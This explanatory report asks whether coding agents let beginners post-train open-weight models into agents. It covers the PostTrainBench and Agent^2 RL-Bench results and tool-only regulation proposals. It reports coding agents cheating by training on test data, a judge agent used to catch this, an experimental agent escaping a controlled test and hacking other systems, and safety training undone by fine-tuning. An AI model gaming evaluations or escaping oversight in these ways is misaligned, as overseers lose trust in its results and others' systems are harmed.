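# Can AI coding agents let beginners train AI agents?

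## What does training an AI agent involve, and why ask whether beginners can do it?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over many steps. At each step the model can call a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, and use the result in the next step. Language models become good at this through training, and until recently the people who could do that training were mostly engineers with years of practice in machine learning. Since 2025, companies have also sold coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs commands by itself until a task is done. These agents can write code that trains other language models. So a novice, here a person without machine learning engineering experience, might now be able to train a published model into an agent by describing the job in plain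 English. Several proposals for regulating AI depend partly on how far that is true.

### From base model to agent

Every language model begins as a base model. Its developer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next word or word fragment (token) in a very large body of text. A base model does little except continue text. It may well follow a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is all the training developers do after this to make the model useful for tasks.

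Training a base model costs far more than a private person could pay, but nobody needs to repeat it, because several companies publish the weights of finished models. These are called open-weight models, and anyone can download, run and train them further. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific assessment set up by some 30 governments, the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, and the gap has been shrinking.

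Suppose a novice has downloaded such a model and wants it to answer questions from a local newspaper's archive, such as what year the ferry to the island stopped running. The novice gives the model a search tool. When the model writes a query between two agreed markers, the software around it pauses the model, runs the search, adds the passages it found to the text, and lets the model continue with another query or an answer. Wolfe's survey of training methods, *Agentic RL*, describes the same loop for ToRL, a project in which a model wrote and ran small pieces of code to solve math problems. The software that supplies the tools and runs the loop is called the scaffold, though many engineers call it the "harness".

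Without further training, the model will probably do this badly. It may paste the whole question into the search box, stop at the first passage, or ignore the passages and guess. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler remedy. The novice collects worked examples, each with a question, a sensible query, the passages that came back and the right answer. A person or a stronger model can write these. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the same text. This imitation ties the model to the search habits in the examples, an objection that ToRL raised against earlier work.

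Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without worked examples. The model attempts the task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A complete attempt recorded for training is called a rollout. RL alternates between collecting rollouts with the current model and using them to update its weights.

To illustrate the update, suppose the model tries the ferry question eight times and succeeds three times. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, as in ToRL, so the average reward is (3 − 5)/8 = −0.25. Each rollout gets an advantage A, its own reward minus that average, which is +1.25 for a success and −0.75 for a failure. The update moves the weights in the direction that raises the sum of A × log p over the eight rollouts, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the text it wrote. This makes queries and answers from the successful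 tries more likely and those from the failures less likely. The passages that the search tool returned are left out of p, since the model did not write them. GRPO, the most common method by Wolfe's account, compares rollouts within a group this way, with refinements. Brown (2026), in *Modern Post-Training*, a talk on the software of the company Prime Intellect, treats SFT as nearly the same calculation, with the advantage fixed at 1 and a teacher supplying the rollouts.

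If all eight tries fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This matters for beginners because RL works only on tasks that the model can already do some of the time.

In ordinary RL for language models, a rollout is a single response. In agentic RL, it is a sequence of actions in an environment, here the searches and the final answer, and the model often gets only one reward, at the end, for the whole sequence. Agentic RL can produce large gains. In ToRL, a mathematics model with seven billion weights was 14.7 percentage points more accurate than a version trained with SFT. The share of problems it tried to solve by writing code rose from 40% to 80% within 100 updates.

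### The stages of a project

An agentic RL project has seven stages. People go back and forth between them, but each asks something different of the person in charge.

*Choosing a model and a training library* mostly requires knowing what exists. A training library is ready-made software that collects rollouts, computes the update and spreads the work over several chips. Tan, Luo and colleagues (2025) released one called rLLM, which they say aims to democratize RL for agents. Users bring their own agent and environment, and the library does the training. Prime Intellect maintains a pair of libraries, verifiers for environments and PrimeRL for training. The model has to fit into the memory of the chips one can afford, the library has to support it, and, for the reason just given, it has to succeed at the task sometimes before training starts.

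*Building the environment* means programming the world in which the model acts. Brown includes in it the data, the scenario, the rules of interaction and the scoring. For the newspaper archive, it would hold a searchable index, a function that takes a query and returns passages, a limit on the number of searches, and a rule for when a rollout ends. This is ordinary software engineering, but it gets harder when the agent's actions change things. An agent that edits files needs a clean copy of them for every rollout, or the changes made in one will affect the next, and a large project may have thousands of rollouts running at once. Brown advises using the environment for evaluation first, because better instructions or a better scaffold may solve the problem without training.

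*Getting data* means finding tasks whose results a program can check. ToRL trained on about 29,000 competition problems and excluded those that were hard to verify, such as proofs. The novice needs questions whose answers are in the archive but which the model cannot answer from memory, so that it has to search. The novice also has to keep some questions out of training for the final test.

The next step is *writing the reward*, the function that reads a rollout and returns a number. Even a three-line reward can be too strict or too lenient. A rule that demands an exact match will fail "14 May 1931" when the answer key has "May 14, 1931". A rule that accepts any response containing the right year will also reward a response that lists every year of the century, and RL will reinforce that habit. Sensible additions may not help either. The ToRL team tried taking off half a point for code that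 did not run, found no benefit, and suspected that the penalty made the model overcautious. Brown describes models that keep lengthening their reasoning because nothing in the reward discourages it. One remedy is a bonus for the shortest correct answer in a group of rollouts, which avoids setting a target length in advance.

*Starting the job* usually means renting GPUs, the graphics chips on which most such training runs. The person has to install compatible software versions, copy the model and data across, choose the settings and launch several cooperating processes. In PrimeRL, one process generates rollouts, another computes updates, and a third passes work between them. The cost depends on the size of the model. At the top end, Brown estimates about $50,000 for 1,000 updates of GLM-5, a very large open-weight model.

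The next task is *repairing the job*, since long runs break. Wolfe quotes one team whose training opened 512 isolated containers in parallel at every round, which overloaded and eventually crashed the program that manages containers. The team had to spread the containers over several machines. Brown describes a fault that produces no error message, in which the software strips a stray line break from the model's output before feeding it back. The text looks the same to a reader, but the trainer and the model are now working from different sequences of tokens. The resulting numerical problems can be subtle and appear late in a large run.

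The last stage is *judging the result*, which means testing whether the trained model beats the one the novice started with by more than chance would explain. The test uses the same scaffold for both models and questions kept out of training. A rising reward curve is not enough evidence of improvement, because the model may have exploited a flaw in the reward or been trained on the test questions. If the old model gets 40 of 100 test questions right and the new one gets 46, the standard error of the difference is about seven points when the two scores are independent, so the six-point gain could well be noise.

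### What a coding agent takes over

A coding agent is an agent in Wolfe's sense, with a language model, instructions, tools and an environment, which here is the user's computer or a rented one. The user types a request, such as "train this model to answer questions from that archive." The scaffold sends the request to the language model with a description of the available tools. The model returns text and a command, and the scaffold runs the command and sends the output back to the model, which produces the next command. If an installation fails because two packages conflict, the model receives the error message, and its next command may well install a different version. This continues until the model's output marks the task as finished, a test passes or the agent reaches a set limit.

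The coding agent uses one language model, the driver model, to help train another, the target model. The driver model is usually a strong commercial system that the user reaches over the internet, while the target model can be small enough for a single rented chip. The same scaffold can run either model. Brown's library runs Codex, Claude Code or the open-source OpenCode unmodified, intercepts their requests and sends them to the target model, so a novice who wants to train a coding agent doesn't have to write an agent loop.

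When a coding agent writes the code, a beginner no longer has to know Python or the settings of a training library, but still has to say precisely what they want and notice when they haven't got it. Coding agents rely on feedback, and some stages of training give much more of it than others. Starting and repairing the job produces many error messages. A reward function that rewards wrong answers produces no error, and the job runs to the end. Test data that leaks into the training set even makes the scores look better. Coding agents should therefore help most with building the environment and with starting and repairing the job, and least with getting data, writing the reward function and judging the result. This is only an expectation. We can test it against the scores of coding agents working alone and against their uplift, which is the difference that access to them makes to what a person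 achieves.

### The proposals to allow only tools

Whether a novice can train an AI agent matters outside the field partly because of proposals that would let developers release AI that answers and assists, but not AI that pursues goals by itself. A set of rules like that is a tool-only regime. Three authors have done most to develop the idea, and they differ somewhat on which systems developers could release.

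In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger of AI comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. What he calls Tool AI does not combine all three. A self-driving car may act by itself because it is narrow, but a very capable general model would have to stay passive or come with strong guarantees of control. Aguirre wants a cap on computation (starting at 10²⁷ elementary operations behind any model's output), strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, and stricter licensing for more capable systems.

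Aguirre argues that open-weight models should get no exemption from safety criteria, and that regulators should assume people will remove any guardrail that can be removed. Aguirre also says powerful systems would need strong limits on public release, comparable to those on the details of nuclear technology, but concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. The note's suggestions are to train models with weak planning ability, or to build "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. If those traits are stored in the weights, further training could undo them. The cap on computation would hardly help, because it counts all the computation used to make a model, and a modest run of agentic RL adds little to that total.

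Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, defines the term more loosely. In *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay against an AI race with China, he describes tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He proposes that governments set safety standards for it, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and keep human-level general AI off the market until its makers can give numerical guarantees of control. His later summary in Web Summit's *The 95% AI* is closer to Aguirre's definition, with tools having only one or two of intelligence, generality and autonomy. The essay doesn't discuss open weights, but a reader raised a related problem in the comments, that people can use a perfectly controllable tool to build something that isn't controllable. Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would presumably also ban fully unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. In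 a July 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he still wanted companies to show that a system is safe before they release it. If that test applied to published weights, it would have to cover what strangers might later train the model to do.

Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and colleagues (2025), proposes a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. They say dangerous agency needs goals, intelligence and "affordances" (the scope to act), and that removing any one should prevent most loss-of-control risks. They also describe how a user could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers with outside software, and feeding the new observations back in. To guard against this,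 they propose using a second copy of the system to block risky answers, though they add that technical measures will not suffice without laws and treaties. In July 2026 Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, published *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, a mathematical safety case for such a predictor. The proposal now covers agents as well as tools, since Bengio explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours how the same mathematics could yield an agent with guarantees.

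A guardrail can protect a service that its operator controls, but someone who has the model's weights can run the model without it. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) says that open weights speed up research, including safety research, and spread power. But he also says that once open-weight models have dangerous capabilities, nobody can keep bad actors from using them, because anyone can delete the code that holds the safety conditions or fine-tune away the safety training.

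People who favour these proposals argue that the scenarios in which humans lose control all involve systems that pursue goals, that tools can deliver most of the benefits in medicine and science, and that a society which waits can still build agents later. They can point to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which an experimental agent broke out of a controlled test and hacked into other companies' systems. Critics reply that the line between tools and agents is hard to draw and harder to enforce. Dean Ball, a policy writer who debated Tegmark in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, stressed the value of experimentation, competitive pressure and the practical obstacles to a ban. Some readers of Tegmark's essay thought its definition of tools was broad enough to include controllable agents. Strict limits on open weights would also concentrate power in the few organisations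 that can train large models, as Bengio acknowledges.

How well a tool-only regime would hold depends partly on what people can do with a model after its release. Scaffolding may be enough to turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues note that even a plain text predictor can serve a goal if the surrounding software keeps putting that goal into its input, which requires no training. Training matters when scaffolding alone produces a poor agent, as would often happen if a regime deliberately released models with weak planning. Keeping the weights private does not remove the problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which as few as ten hostile examples, at a cost of under $0.20, undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service. However, removing refusals is much easier than teaching a model to plan, and a company can monitor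 how customers use its service but not what people do with downloaded weights.

The remaining question is how many people could do the training. If converting a tool-like model into an agent takes a skilled team, a regime has to deter a limited set of organisations, many of them known. But if a novice with a coding agent can do it, releasing a capable tool-like model is close to releasing an agent. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, written in 2024 before Claude Code existed, Bengio accepted that open release gives more people access, but added that "it still takes technical expertise to fine-tune these systems".

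## Can a coding agent fine-tune a language model by itself?

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark that measures how much of that expertise a coding agent can supply. It gave coding agents a small base model, one graphics chip and ten hours to work without human help, then scored the resulting model. The tasks are simpler than agentic RL, and most have little to do with agents, but each requires nearly all the stages of a training project, from finding data to testing the result.

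### How PostTrainBench works

Every run pairs one base model with one test. The four base models are Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. All four are tiny compared with commercial systems and fit on a single Nvidia H100, a GPU made for data centers. The agent gets ten hours on that GPU, open internet access and a computer with the usual packages installed. It gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings.

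The seven tests cover different skills. GSM8K has school-level math word problems, and AIME 2025 has problems from a hard mathematics competition. GPQA has graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In HumanEval, the model completes short Python functions. The tasks in ArenaHard-Writing and HealthBench-Easy, a set of 245 medical conversations, have no single right answer, so another language model, GPT-5-mini, grades the responses. The last test, BFCL, comes closest to what agents do. The model reads a request and a description of a software function, then has to write a call to that function with exactly the right arguments. However, BFCL tests one call at a time, not a long sequence of them.

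The agent also receives a script, evaluate.py, that scores the current model on the test, and it can run this script as often as time allows. So it can compare versions of its model on the same questions that decide the final score, which probably inflates that score a little.

The benchmark scores each agent by averaging its results on each test over the four models, then taking a weighted average of the seven tests. Tests that are harder to improve on get more weight. Each weight is inversely proportional to the gap between the average score of the four base models and that of their official versions, the finished assistants that Alibaba, Hugging Face and Google released. The gap is 27.5 points on competition mathematics (from 1.7% to 29.2%) and 83.5 points on function calling (from 1.5% to 85.0%), so a point gained in mathematics counts about three times as much. After scaling so that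 all seven weights add up to one, mathematics has a weight of 0.227 and function calling 0.075.

Under this formula, closing the whole gap on any one test adds about 6.2 points to the combined score. Base models score 7.5% overall and official models 51.1%, and an agent's position between those two figures is the average share of the gap it closed. An agent that scores 29.3% has closed half the gap on average.

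After each run, a second coding agent (Codex, running GPT-5.1 Codex) checks the first agent's code for cheating. Its instructions describe the code as a student's work and tell it to decide whether any training data came from the test, and whether the student fine-tuned or submitted a model other than the assigned one. If it cannot tell whether the training data overlaps with the test, it must treat the data as forbidden. A flagged run gets the base model's score. Rank and colleagues added this judge after early agents had cheated, and they concede that it can miss cheating or flag honest runs.

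### One run from start to finish

The paper includes a condensed log of one run, in which Claude Code, using Anthropic's Opus 4.5, trained Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions for HumanEval. The agent first wrote a seven-item to-do list, checked the timer and confirmed that it had an H100. It then ran the evaluation script on 20 problems, and the base model solved none.

Next it searched the web for a public collection of programming exercises and wrote a program to train the model using SFT with LoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The program also used a list of more than 70 function names from HumanEval to filter out training exercises that resembled test problems. The instructions prohibited training on test data but didn't mention a filter.

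The agent set its first training job to go through 203,178 examples twice. The scaffold's time limit ended the job after five hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% done and its progress display showed nine hours still to go. The whole job would have taken almost 15 hours, and the agent had only ten in total. An engineer would probably have worked that out from the progress display in the first few minutes. When the agent next checked the timer, it had less than four hours left.

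The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, doubled the batch size (the number of examples the chip processes together) and went through the data once. This job finished, but the evaluation script then crashed because the trained model's folder lacked a file called preprocessor_config.json. Gemma 3 can also process images, and the software that runs it needs that file even when the input is all text. The agent identified the cause, downloaded the file from Google's original release and ran the test again. The model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With 48 minutes on the timer, the agent trained again on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. The run took 104 turns and nine hours and 20 minutes, and the calls to Opus 4.5 cost $4.62.

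A beginner would have struggled with most of this. Someone who didn't know that Gemma 3 handles images would have had trouble explaining the crash and might not have thought to filter the exercises. The log also fits the expectation that coding agents do best when they get error messages. The missing file produced an error immediately, and the agent fixed it. The oversized job gave no error for almost six hours and used more than half of the budget.

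### The results of March 2026

In the first published results, the best agent was Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which scored 23.2%, three times the score of the base models but less than half that of the official ones. Scores had risen quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Opus 4.5, released two months later.

Rank and colleagues also tested the base models without any training, putting a few worked examples in front of each question, a technique called few-shot prompting. The models scored 18.1%, more than most of the agents achieved in up to ten hours of training.

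The reason is that the base models were more capable than their scores suggested. On GPQA, which has four choices per question, they scored 8.5% on average, far below the 25% that guessing would give. They often failed to answer in a format the scoring program could read. A few examples in the prompt or a short round of SFT can teach a model the right format. For this reason, Rank and colleagues expected the climb from 7.5% to around 30% to be fairly easy, but thought that getting close to 50% would take harder methods, such as RL or learning from a stronger model.

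Opus 4.6's advantage over prompting came from function calling. Its fine-tuning raised the score on that test from 1.5% to 75.9%, while adding examples to the prompt raised it only to 1.7%. The other six tests together added about 17.5 points to its combined score, compared with about 18.0 for base models that were only prompted. On Python functions, the prompted models scored 31.5% and the fine-tuned models 24.7%.

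However, averages over four models hide some real gains. With examples in the prompt and no training, Qwen3-4B solved 67.7% of the Python problems, while Gemma-3-4B solved 0.5%. The 37.3% in the example run was therefore an improvement on what a user could have got from Gemma-3-4B by prompting.

In a few cases the agents beat the official models. Codex with GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. An agent also brought SmolLM3-3B to 91% on that test, against 84% for the version Hugging Face had trained to use tools. On GPQA, one run with Gemma-3-4B reached 33% against an official 31%, a margin small enough to be chance. The agents had ten hours on one GPU, while official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours. But they only had to prepare for one test, and Google and Hugging Face were building general assistants. GPT-5.1 Codex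 Max also trained on the test questions in several of its function-calling runs. The judge presumably reset those runs to the base model's score, so the 89% probably comes from a clean run, but the contamination is a reason not to rely on that figure alone.

The March results suggest that an agent's success can depend heavily on its scaffold and vary widely between runs. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own Codex but 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode, which is barely better than no training. The scaffold doesn't matter as much for every driver model, as Opus 4.5 did equally well in Claude Code and OpenCode. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation of Opus 4.6's combined score was only 1.8 points, but it was 17.8 points on the function-calling test and 19.3 on school mathematics. This variation matters little to a researcher who averages 84 runs, but a novice who runs one task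 once could get a result far from the average.

### Later versions and the current standing

Those figures are now out of date. In the version of *PostTrainBench* for ICML, a machine learning conference held in summer 2026, the best agent already scored 27.9%. The benchmark's team released version 1.1 in July to make cheating harder, and in September it published judge rules for version 1.2 that cover the use of outside AI services.

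*TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper from researchers in Beijing and at Alibaba, lists the published scores of eight general-purpose coding agents on version 1.1. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 36.2%, followed by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 32.9% and Claude Code with the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 32.0%. By the measure above, GPT-5.6 Sol closed about two thirds of the gap between base and official models. The table compares it with the best agent of March and with the base and official models, which no agent trained.

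| Test | Weight | Base models, examples in prompt | Opus 4.6 (March) | GPT-5.6 Sol (version 1.1) | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 0.227 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.225 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench-Easy) | 0.184 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.106 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
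| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.094 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-Writing) | 0.090 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 0.075 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| Combined score | | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

The models that GPT-5.6 Sol fine-tunes beat the prompted base models on all seven tests, and on most by a wide margin. So coding agents can now teach a model more than how to format its answers, though the objection that they couldn't was fair in March. Scores on competition mathematics have hardly improved. Long reasoning matters most on that test, and a few hours of training a model to imitate examples may be the wrong way to teach it.

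Some newer agents download a larger open-weight model, have it write answers, and train the small model to imitate them. The rules allow this method, which is called distillation. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, examined logs from agents driven by several different models and found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used it in 10 of its 28 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used it for the writing and medical tests. Gao and colleagues worry that such a fairly simple method may be inflating the scores. That may make the benchmark a worse measure of research skill, but distillation would still be useful to a novice who wants a working model.

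Neither of the two November papers reports a score under version 1.2. A higher score under that version would not by itself show progress, because scores from different versions are not directly comparable. A run that the judge flags gets the base score, so a stricter judge can lower an agent's result and a more lenient one can raise it, even if the agent has not changed. Scores also depend on details of the set-up. GPT-5.4 got 20.2% in the March paper and 19.0% in the later published results, while another group using a different Nvidia chip measured 23.2% for the same model in the same scaffold. Even when papers repeat the same result, their figures can differ. Gao and colleagues give 33.8% for Opus 4.8 under version 1.1, almost a percentage point more than *TrainExplorer* does.

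Scores on the full benchmark can also be confused with scores on PostTrainBench-Lite, a shorter version that OpenAI introduced in the safety documentation for GPT-5.6. The short version covers three of the base models and four of the tests, allows five hours, and sets the base model's score to 0 and the official model's to 100. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on both versions, and it scored 27.8 on the full benchmark and 53.0 on the short one. Someone who didn't know the scores came from different versions might conclude that the model's ability had nearly doubled.

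### What written-down workflows add

All the agents in the table worked from general instructions. Several groups have asked how much better a coding agent gets when somebody writes down what an experienced engineer would do. This matters for beginners because they could download a written workflow.

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote rules and scripts for each part of the work, based on mistakes they saw in agents that had only a command line. Those agents packed training examples together incorrectly or used the wrong chat template, the markers that separate a user's words from the model's. The resulting data was poor and often crashed the training program. Under the new rules, the agent has to look at how the test presents its questions before it builds a data set. It has to train with one fixed library, LlamaFactory, and run a small trial before any large job. Such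 a trial might have saved the almost six hours that Opus 4.5 lost. After each evaluation, the agent has to look at 15 random answers and decide whether the main fault lies in the data, the training or the formatting. It then logs what it has tried so that later steps can refer to it.

With these workflows, GPT-5.4's score in Codex rose from 23.2% to 26.9%. That gain is not large compared with the 2.4 points by which Rank and colleagues saw GPT-5.4 vary between runs, but GPT-5.4 also gained 3.6 points in OpenCode, and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. The workflows seem to help agents driven by weaker models most.

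Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the workflows one at a time, using Qwen3-4B as the target model. The full set scored 32.6%, and the bare command line scored 26.7%. The score was 29.1% without the rules for data, 20.2% without those for training, and about 24% without those for evaluation or for planning and logging. These last three sets did worse than no workflows. Without the evaluation rules, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%. Removing the log had nearly the same effect, because the agent lost track of which model to test. A beginner who copies only part of an expert's procedure may therefore get no benefit from it.

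In *TrainExplorer*, a planning agent first picks promising methods from a library of more than 300 papers. The system then changes only one thing per experiment to show which changes help. Without such a plan, coding agents tend to stick with the first method they choose. With GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the driver model, the score rose from 31.7% in plain Claude Code to 39.0%, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol achieved without help. In a smaller test on Qwen3-1.7B, removing the planning lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change rule lowered it by 3.6.

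Gao and colleagues added more advice to the AutoTrainess workflows to prevent common mistakes. In samples of 100 runs, the number that trained on too little data fell from 22 to 3, and the number that ended without submitting a model fell from 4 to 0. They then trained an open-weight driver model with 35 billion parameters on successful runs, which raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 30.0%.

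However, workflows become less valuable as driver models improve. Under version 1.1, GPT-5.4 scored 19.0%, GPT-5.5 27.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36.2%, all in plain Codex. Each step is larger than the gain from AutoTrainess, and the user only has to choose the newer model. Over time, driver models seem to acquire the expertise that an engineer can write down. Until they do, a novice can get it from a workflow, if they know the workflow exists.

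### What a novice would still have to supply

The instructions PostTrainBench gives agents contain no expertise in training. The agent must make a given model excel at a given test through "systematic research and experimentation", with complete freedom over data and methods. A beginner could have written these instructions, so the results above are good evidence that a person can get a small model fine-tuned without knowing what LoRA or a batch size is.

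Much of the expert's work goes into what surrounds those instructions, including choosing base models that fit on the chip, installing software that runs them, and passing on lessons from earlier failures. One note tells the agent to ignore certain error messages from the evaluation script and which settings to lower if memory runs out. Claude Code gets an extra instruction to wait for its jobs to finish, because it may otherwise end the session and kill them. These notes are minor, but a novice would have to discover the problems before writing them.

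PostTrainBench is harder than real life in one respect, because the agent must start with a base model, and much of the early gain comes from teaching that model to answer in a usable form. A novice would download the official version, which is already a decent assistant, and try to make it better at one particular task. PostTrainBench provides less evidence about that. The closest it comes is the few cases in which an agent beat the official model, and on the averages in the table this happened only in function calling. Function calling is a relevant skill for the newspaper archive agent from the previous section, but that agent also needs to chain several searches and read the results.

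The data would also be harder to find. Every public test has a large amount of similar public material. Opus 4.5 found its programming exercises with one web search, and Gao and colleagues describe an agent that got its gains in school mathematics from two well-known collections of problems. Nobody has published thousands of questions about a local newspaper's archive, so the coding agent would have to write them, probably with the help of a larger model, and their quality would depend on whether anyone checked them.

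PostTrainBench tests models of up to four billion weights on one chip, and *TrainExplorer* names larger models and training across several chips as open questions. The models of concern under a tool-only regime are also far larger than four billion weights. A novice could choose a small model, but would get a weak agent.

The largest difference between the benchmark and a novice's project is that the benchmark supplies an evaluation script. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, notes that the benchmark permits no human interaction during a run. The agent can work alone because it can run the script at any time to check whether its last change helped, which is what it most needs to know, and no person has to interpret error messages. In a real project, the novice has to define a good answer, which for the archive means supplying the test questions and the matching rule. A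 coding agent can write both on request. But if it writes the test as well as the training program, a mistake in the test will look like progress, and only the novice is in a position to notice.

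## Can a coding agent build reinforcement learning for agents?

In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues let the coding agent choose the training method, and an agent could achieve a lot with SFT. SFT is easier to program than agentic RL because the training data are a file of finished text. The file stays the same during the run, so the coding agent can check it for faults beforehand. In agentic RL, the target model produces the data during the run, and the coding agent has to build the system that makes this happen.

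### What agentic RL adds to the job

The reinforcement learning system has a server that runs the target model to generate rollouts and a trainer that uses finished rollouts to update the model. The two usually share a pool of GPUs. The server needs the new weights after every update, or it will keep generating rollouts from an old version of the model. The coding agent also has to decide how many GPUs each part gets. The trainer sits idle if the server has too few, and rollouts pile up and go stale before the trainer reaches them if the server has too many.

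The environment has to keep running throughout training, usually in many copies. In the coding-agent stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, the model issues tens to hundreds of shell commands per task. Each reward requires starting a sandbox, an isolated container in which the commands run, and then running a test suite. Because this takes so much computation, the developers trained on only about 4,000 tasks and left about 10,000 others unused.

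If the model issues 80 commands and the tests fail, the single reward at the end doesn't show which command was the mistake. The failure may not even be the model's fault. When a container crashes, a carelessly written program records a reward of zero, and training then makes the model less likely to repeat what it was doing at the time. The log shows another failed attempt, with no error message.

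### How Agent^2 RL-Bench works

*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft benchmark published in April and revised in May, tests whether coding agents can build reinforcement learning for agents. Each run starts in an isolated workspace with a base model, task data, instructions and a grading API (an interface through which the coding agent submits its work and gets a score). The agent can train, submit and try again until a fixed budget runs out. A recorder saves every submission and code change, and a second tool turns these records into a report on the run.

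The six tasks fall into three levels. At the lowest level, a fixed rule scores the target model's answers, so the coding agent can work with a static set of questions. At the middle level, a judge scores the answers. The highest level requires agentic RL, in which the target model acts in a live environment and the coding agent has to collect rollouts during training. Chen and colleagues ran the tasks with five agent systems and six driver models.

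The best-known of the interactive tasks is ALFWorld, a household game played entirely in text. The game describes a room and sets a goal, such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine. The model replies with an action, such as opening a cabinet or washing the mug in the sink, and the game describes what happened. There are six kinds of goal, which involve moving, cleaning, heating, cooling or examining objects. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual protocol, which allows 50 turns per game and tests on 140 games in familiar rooms and 134 in room layouts that did not appear in training. Another 3,553 games are for training, according to *AgentWorld* (2026).

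### The run that reached 93%

In one run, a coding agent raised the target model's success rate on ALFWorld from 4.85% to 93.28%. The April version gave the starting score as 5.97%. The final score equals 125 wins in 134 games, the number of games in unfamiliar layouts. The coding agent warmed up the model with a short round of SFT, then switched to GRPO with rollouts from the live game.

DeepSeek researchers introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024. It works like the ferry example, except that after subtracting the group's average reward, it also divides by the group's standard deviation.

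Suppose the model plays the mug game eight times and wins twice, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each win gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each loss gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If the model had won six times, each win would get about 0.58 and each loss about −1.73. The rarer result in a group therefore has the larger effect per try.

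GRPO also limits how far one batch can push the model, which reduces the effect of a few lucky games. For each token the model wrote, the trainer computes r, the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. A token in a winning try adds r × A to the quantity that training increases, where A is the advantage, but the trainer caps r at a value such as 1.2. Making that token 1.5 times as likely therefore adds no more than making it 1.2 times as likely.

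The arithmetic also explains the warm-up, since the model learns nothing from a group without a win. At a win rate of 4.85%, if all games were equally hard, about 67% of groups of eight tries would contain no win (0.9515⁸). In practice the share would be higher, because the few wins would cluster in the easiest games. If the warm-up raised the win rate to 40%, the share would fall below 2% under the same assumption of equal difficulty.

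Professional researchers use much the same recipe. In one experiment in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026), a model with four billion weights first imitated 5,120 games played by a teacher model, in 40 training steps, and then continued with GRPO and no teacher. In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), plain GRPO without a warm-up reached average success rates of 72.8% and 77.6% in two sets of ALFWorld results, using 16 games per update, eight tries per game and four H100 chips. These figures are not strictly comparable with the coding agent's 93.28%, because the target models and budgets differ and the coding agent could resubmit until it got a good score. Still, the coding agent chose a sensible recipe and made it work.

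### Where the agents failed

That run was an exception. On DeepSearchQA, a set of questions that take many web searches to answer, the April version reports a gain of only 2.75 points, which is within the noise of the evaluation. This task most resembles the newspaper archive. ALFWorld, by contrast, has a small set of possible actions, a game that runs quickly on one machine and a clear rule for winning. A web research agent can type anything into the search box, and many different searches can lead to the same wrong answer.

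The choice of driver model also mattered. With the scaffold fixed, changing the driver moved the gain on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 percentage points. A novice who picks the wrong driver would watch the coding agent write plausible code for hours and end up with a model no better than the one they downloaded. Part of that difference may be luck, because a single run can't show how often the same agent would succeed again. In the revised version, *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, Chen and colleagues stress that results on interactive tasks differ widely between single runs, and conclude that stable RL training by coding agents "remains rare under fixed budgets".

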